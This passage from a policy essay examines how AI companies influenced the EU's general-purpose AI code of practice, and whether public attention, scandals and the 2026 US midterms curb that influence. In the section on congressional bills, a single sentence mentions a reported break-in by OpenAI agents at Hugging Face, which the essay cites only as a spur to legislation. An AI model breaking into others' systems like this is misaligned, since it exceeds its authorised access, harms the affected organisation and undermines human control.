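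The sequence of events suggests that the companies won, but the drafters also had a legal reason to agree with them. The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models, and discrimination arguably falls outside that definition because primitive models can discriminate too. Even before the change, the second draft classed discriminatory bias as a "propensity" of models and persuasion as a "capability". CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that the Act itself acknowledges international approaches that treat harmful bias and discrimination as risks, and that the wide use of these models would amplify them. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to Virkkunen to express "great concern" about the treatment of fundamental rights.

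In April 2025 Microsoft, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the drafters to take manipulation off the compulsory list as well. It argued similarly that manipulation was not specific to high-impact capabilities, depended heavily on the product built around a model, and already fell under one of the Act's prohibitions. The drafters refused, and the final code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess manipulation.

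So a request from a large company was not enough to change the code. The most likely explanation is that lobbying succeeded on the issue of discrimination because it gave the drafters a reading of the Act they could defend, but we can't tell from the published drafts whether the drafters would have reached that reading without it.

### Outside evaluators

Companies lost more clearly on outside testing. Under the second draft, providers were expected to give external evaluators enough time, computing power and engineering support, with "non-restrictive" access to the model. In its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google replied that mandatory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to the terms of access. From the other side, Küsters complained that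 even the third draft left the role of external evaluation unclear.

Microsoft asked for the third draft to encourage outside assessment rather than require it, and only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, qualified assessors were available, and the provider lacked sufficient expertise of its own. The last condition would have exempted most of the large AI companies, which employ many of the field's specialists.

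The final code requires independent external evaluation of systemic-risk models unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the provider searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions resemble Microsoft's first two conditions, but the code has none for in-house expertise. The companies' privileged access therefore did not free them from an expensive and awkward duty, though they may have helped to make it easier to meet.

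### Copyright checks on training data

The copyright chapter was the most bitterly contested. The second draft would have required companies that acquired a dataset from someone else to carry out "copyright due diligence". They would have had to ask the supplier for assurances, check whether these were plausible and, if they were inadequate, examine random samples of the data. Microsoft wanted this measure deleted, arguing that it would reverse the burden of proof by making companies prove their compliance. Authors' groups wanted the code to require more. Nina George of the European Writers' Council said that without a list of every work used in training, authors could neither file complaints nor check whether companies had respected their opt-outs.

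Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts the second draft's due diligence with the third draft's promise to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The drafts do differ, but less than this contrast suggests, because the second already asked only for "reasonable and proportionate efforts". Microsoft exaggerated too, since the same measure in the second draft expressly did not require a work-by-work check. The third draft mainly dropped the duty to test the supplier's assurances.

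The final code then dropped the measure on third-party datasets. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that companies weakened the code, because Microsoft asked for a deletion and got one, against the wishes of the people the measure was meant to protect. Failing to check where a purchased dataset came from no longer breaches the code, although copyright law still applies.

Other parts of the copyright chapter became stricter after the third draft. That draft called for "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk that a model's output would copy protected works, while the final code requires appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent such copying. CCIA Europe may have been referring partly to this change when it said the section had worsened. Rightsholders are also an organised interest with money and lawyers, so copyright was partly a contest between industries, and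 Culpepper's theory doesn't predict which side wins such a contest.

### Influence that the drafts do not reveal

Comparing drafts of the code can't reveal duties that people were afraid to propose. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine the management of information that reaches officials.

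Lobbying papers and workshops belong mostly to advocacy and information management, so the written record of the code covers only some of these channels. The study reports the beliefs of a small group of experts in a different political system, and it was not designed to measure whether any channel changed a rule.

Companies may gain less influence from formal comments than from access to regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 American consultations about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, and universities, governments and civil society cited significantly more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information through public comments alone. It did not examine private meetings such as the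 provider workshops.

A broader criticism is that the code gives companies too large a role even where its wording is strict. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compared the code with the AI Act and an EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines. They examined the visions of the future in each document and who is entrusted with governing safety. They found that the EU divides responsibility between its own institutions and large technology companies, which become "co-stewards" of regulation, and they warned of regulatory capture.

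Their method is better suited to studying how the EU thinks of AI companies than to studying influence, because three finished documents cannot show who persuaded whom. It is also hard to avoid sharing some responsibility with the company that builds a model, since that company knows the most about it. The finding matters most for duties that let the company decide what counts as compliance.

### What Commitment 8 leaves open

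Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, is a good example of such a duty. Its first measure requires providers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The second requires them to give the people with these responsibilities appropriate resources, and the third requires them to promote a healthy risk culture.

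Two companies could organise themselves very differently and both claim to have done all this. On 28 October 2026, more than fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission published a report on how to read the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report concentrates on the first measure because it most needs clarification. It analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and offers providers a detailed checklist.

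Companies had to make their own interpretations in the meantime, and a regulator may hesitate to overturn a practice that several of them have already adopted. One can infer from Culpepper's theory that business would have more influence at this stage than during the drafting, because even fewer outsiders are following it. But vagueness does not always help companies. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) complained about broad but vaguely worded assessment duties in the final code, since a company that guesses wrong could face a fine.

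### Signatures and enforcement

Most leading Western providers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign, and Kaplan said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). The other companies did not abandon the code in response, which suggests that one company's threat to stay out had less influence than it had seemed to have in February.

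Meta kept lobbying after the code was published. In September 2025 it sent the German economy ministry a paper on EU rules for AI, and the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026) lists revising the code among its aims. The entry was still current in mid-2026.

The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, when the period of leniency for signatories also ended. Two days earlier, OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover (Euronews, 2026, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*). They apply to breaches of the Act, so Meta can be fined as well. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

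## Would public attention reduce business influence?

Lobbyists, experts and campaigners followed the drafting of the code, but hardly any ordinary voters did. Culpepper's 2011 theory implies that companies would have found the text harder to influence if voters had been watching. In newer work, he examines how an issue that voters have ignored becomes one they care about.

### How scandals lead to new rules

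Culpepper and Lee (2026), in *Billionaire Backlash*, argue that a corporate scandal can reduce business influence. They start with latent opinion, the political scientist V. O. Key's term for views that people hold but do not act on, because issues such as immigration and taxes crowd them out. A scandal makes many people angry about the same thing at once and helps them connect complaints they had never put into words, which gives politicians a reason to respond. The details of the response usually come from a "policy entrepreneur", someone who has promoted a solution for years and has a proposal ready.

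The book opens with Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which exposed conditions in American meatpacking in 1906. Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, says in Simon's *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy* that Congress had already considered about 200 food safety bills and that lobbies had defeated them all. After Sinclair's revelations, beef sales halved, and Theodore Roosevelt signed a law within months.

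California's privacy law followed similar steps. In early 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart was collecting signatures for a privacy ballot measure. That March, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In June the legislature passed a privacy law, and Mactaggart withdrew his measure in return. The scandal can explain why the law passed so easily, but not what was in it, since Mactaggart's proposal came first. He could also threaten to take his measure to voters, which most policy entrepreneurs can't do. Companies had reason to prefer an ordinary law, because legislators can amend it more easily than one passed by voters.

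Some scandals change nothing, and Lee told Simon that divisions of party and race can be the reason, as when petrochemical companies destroyed a historically Black town near Lake Charles, Louisiana, and other Louisianans hardly reacted. Karpf, a media scholar who reviewed the book favourably, adds that the public first has to hear about a scandal, and that billionaires now own many of the outlets that would have to report it.

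### What Culpepper expects for AI

In June 2026, Culpepper applied the argument to AI in Democracy Paradox's *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*. He said the public wants regulation and guardrails, while political leaders, like their donors in the AI industry, want to "let it rip". AI companies had so far persuaded politicians not to slow the race towards artificial general intelligence, he said, but he doubted that this would last.

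He could imagine several triggers, including mass job losses, an attack that uses AI to shut down hospitals, and a financial crash that spreads through AI companies' stakes in one another. People might blame the whole sector, as many blamed the banks after 2008, even without proof that a particular company had broken the law.

Culpepper conceded that governments "almost inevitably over-regulate" at such moments and that some of the rules will be bad, but he expects governments to roll those back later. He thinks waiting for ideal policy is worse, because in the meantime the side with the most money decides what counts as ideal. His host, Justin Kempf, objected that governments tend to add new rules without removing old ones. Culpepper replied that the usual examples, such as housing, involve rules that stop governments from acting, not rules that restrain companies.

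The EU's decision in 2026 to streamline its AI rules suggests that legislators can loosen a law fairly soon after passing it. But Culpepper's theory implies that if they fix it after voters have lost interest, business will have more say over which rules count as bad.

### Widespread concern, low priority

Salience depends on how AI ranks against other issues, so a poll that asks only whether people worry about AI does not measure it. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two polls from just before the November 2026 American midterms. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll that let voters name any issue, less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important to their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the most important problem facing the country.

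*The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is compatible with few voters naming AI as their top issue, because a voter can have many major factors but only one top issue. Together, the results mean that AI bothers a lot of people but still has low salience.

AI was becoming a noisy issue before many voters ranked it first, since politicians were already behaving as if voters would notice. The Democrats' congressional campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races, and technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising.

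### An experiment on politicising AI

Culpepper's argument depends on attention turning existing concern into political pressure. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested a similar idea on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, or no statement. They then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether participants would sign one of three petitions.

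Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The statements changed these shares as follows, in percentage points:

| Statement | Wanted intervention | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The statements moved opinion in the expected directions, but none made people more ready to act. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. All three statements slightly raised support for regulating big technology companies, so the pessimistic statement had no distinctive effect on that support.

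This is a problem for anyone who expects speeches about AI to mobilise voters, but less of a problem for Culpepper and Lee. In a scandal, people hear repeatedly about a real event and have a company to blame, whereas these participants read a few paragraphs once. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to a scandal, did not reduce willingness to sign. The researchers also suggested that their results explain why parties had avoided AI, but by 2026 American candidates were campaigning on it.

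The choice of message may also affect whether people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk the least. But Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement was already about jobs, so a better theme does not guarantee action.

### Leicht's case against raising salience

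Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects AI to become more salient but thinks this will make policy worse. He argues in *Seductive Salience* that voters will attach existing grievances to AI whether or not it caused them. For example, once AI job losses are a public issue, people will blame AI for unemployment of any cause. Support for a rule would then depend more on the state of the economy than on the rule's merits.

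Leicht thinks high salience works well for blocking proposals. His example is the 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes a Senate committee "quietly crafting" a new version of the moratorium while attention was on a feud between Donald Trump and Elon Musk. The plan failed that summer when Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise less than a day after it became known, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. The moratorium's opponents, who ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear that AI will kill everyone, could unite to reject it without agreeing on what to do instead.

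Writing a good rule is harder, and for frontier safety Leicht would rather have experts from industry and the pro-regulation side compromise before voters get involved. He admits that this delays the public's say. His proposal in effect defends quiet politics, and it assumes that the two sides are evenly matched enough to strike a fair bargain. Leicht believes they are, because the pro-regulation side is now well funded. Culpepper's case for public attention assumes the opposite, that moneyed interests usually win when voters aren't following an issue.

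Both men accept that noisy politics produces imprecise rules. They disagree about whether quiet politics produces rules that are precise in the public's favour.

### Business in earlier noisy fights

Research on lobbying in the United States partly supports Culpepper. *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, a review article, describes Mark Smith's study of well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and reports that the Chamber tended to lose unless it had public opinion on its side. The issues that unite all of business often draw a lot of public attention, which gives politicians an electoral reason to resist. But Smith's finding does not isolate the effect of attention, because it also depends on which side the public takes.

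The same review also includes evidence that complicates the rival views. Baumgartner and his co-authors followed nearly one hundred randomly chosen lobbying issues and found almost no relationship between money and policy change, partly because rich and poor groups often joined the same coalition. This finding is a problem for Hacker and Pierson's view. Martin Gilens compared public preferences on 1,779 issues with policy four years later and found that affluent citizens had a substantial effect on policy, while average citizens had little or none. His finding is a problem for Iversen and Soskice's view, unless their decisive voters are richer than average.

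Business can also win in public, as German banks did over capital rules, and companies can lobby more when they expect new rules. Nvidia spent $1.9 million on lobbying in one quarter of 2025, up from $80,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic each set a company record, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

### ChatGPT and the AI Act

Attention to AI also surged in Europe after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated systems mainly by their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU "scrambled" to modify the Act. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the final law includes them.

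The public attention that followed ChatGPT's release probably made the rules on general-purpose AI stronger and harder to drop, but the subject was already on the agenda. National governments had been working for months on a negotiating position that covered general-purpose AI, and they adopted it on 6 December 2022, less than a week after the release.

The binding duties nearly disappeared despite public attention. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy called for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, so structural power is a plausible explanation. The December compromise kept the duties in the law.

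The EU therefore decided in public that providers of these models would have duties, then left much of the detail to the code of practice and later standards. Culpepper's theory predicts this pattern, although companies did not win everything at that stage. The pattern fits Hacker and Pierson's view equally well. General-purpose models probably never became salient to European voters in Culpepper's sense. Battiston and colleagues found that AI did not feature prominently in European party platforms. ChatGPT caught the attention mostly of politicians, officials and journalists.

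### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

The American midterms appear to have been a defeat for the AI industry. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused campaign groups, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. The main industry network, Leading the Future, had backing from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By Gage's count, it lost all three competitive races it entered. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one of its races as competitive, and it lost that one too.

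The election is a poor test of salience, however, because Democrats won almost everywhere. Public First, the main safety network, supported candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. This suggests party mattered far more than a candidate's position on AI. Hashim concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes, but The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the result partly to Democrats' use of voter anxiety about AI and technology.

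Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, so AI companies and their leaders were funding both sides, and this was not a contest between business and the public. Culpepper's theory makes no prediction when business is divided. The side with more money did better, as Hacker and Pierson would expect.

Local votes on data centres are more informative. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. Merchant (2026) points out in *A generative election* that a year or two earlier most people had taken the spread of data centres for granted. Voters were deciding directly on the industry, with no candidate or party on the ballot line. But they were voting on buildings they can see and whose effect on electricity bills they can worry about. Rejecting a data centre does not mean that a voter has a view on how to test a model.

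### The bills in Congress

Congress began to take frontier AI more seriously before the election. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented cyber capabilities. Senior officials in the Trump administration changed their tone after months of dismissing national security risks from AI. The shift occurred among officials rather than voters, so the mechanism differs from the one in *Billionaire Backlash*.

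In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks later. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The discussion draft predates the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, so legislators had a text ready when the incident gave them another reason to act. In that respect, the events resemble Culpepper and Lee's account.

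By December there were three serious bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

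None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The June draft included a sweeping override of such laws, which Bullock criticised, so the debate moved a long way in six months. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill early in 2027, though Trump would have to sign it. Until Congress passes a bill, these three suggest that politicians want to look tough on AI, but they don't show that companies have lost.

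Companies also brought their own proposals. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft law that its spokesperson said would require testing, public reporting, independent evaluation and strong security (New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026)). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stricter rules. Culpepper and Lee's policy entrepreneurs are mostly reformers, but if politicians need a text quickly, the firm with the most lawyers and technical staff is also well placed to supply one.

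### Attention to AI and attention to a rule

Public attention to AI is uneven across topics. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared about five million Twitter messages on AI from the public with those from members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. The public's messages about the economy led politicians' attention to AI in general, but its messages about ethics did not. Twitter users are not typical voters, and the messages predate ChatGPT, but the result fits the later emphasis on jobs and electricity bills.

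Technical rules are even further from these concerns. Voters might demand that someone test AI models, and the December bills respond to that demand. Hardly any voter will have an opinion on what makes an evaluator independent or how much risk is acceptable, and those choices will determine how strict the law is in practice. The bills leave many of these choices for later. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations to do the testing, which would again give private bodies an important role, as in the EU. The SAFE AI Act would keep testing inside the government, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Companies would have that long to lobby the new regulator, and voters may well have moved on by then.

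A second scandal could draw public attention back to the details, as Enron did in accounting. For AI, that would probably require a failure people can trace to a particular rule, such as a model that passed an official test and then caused serious harm.
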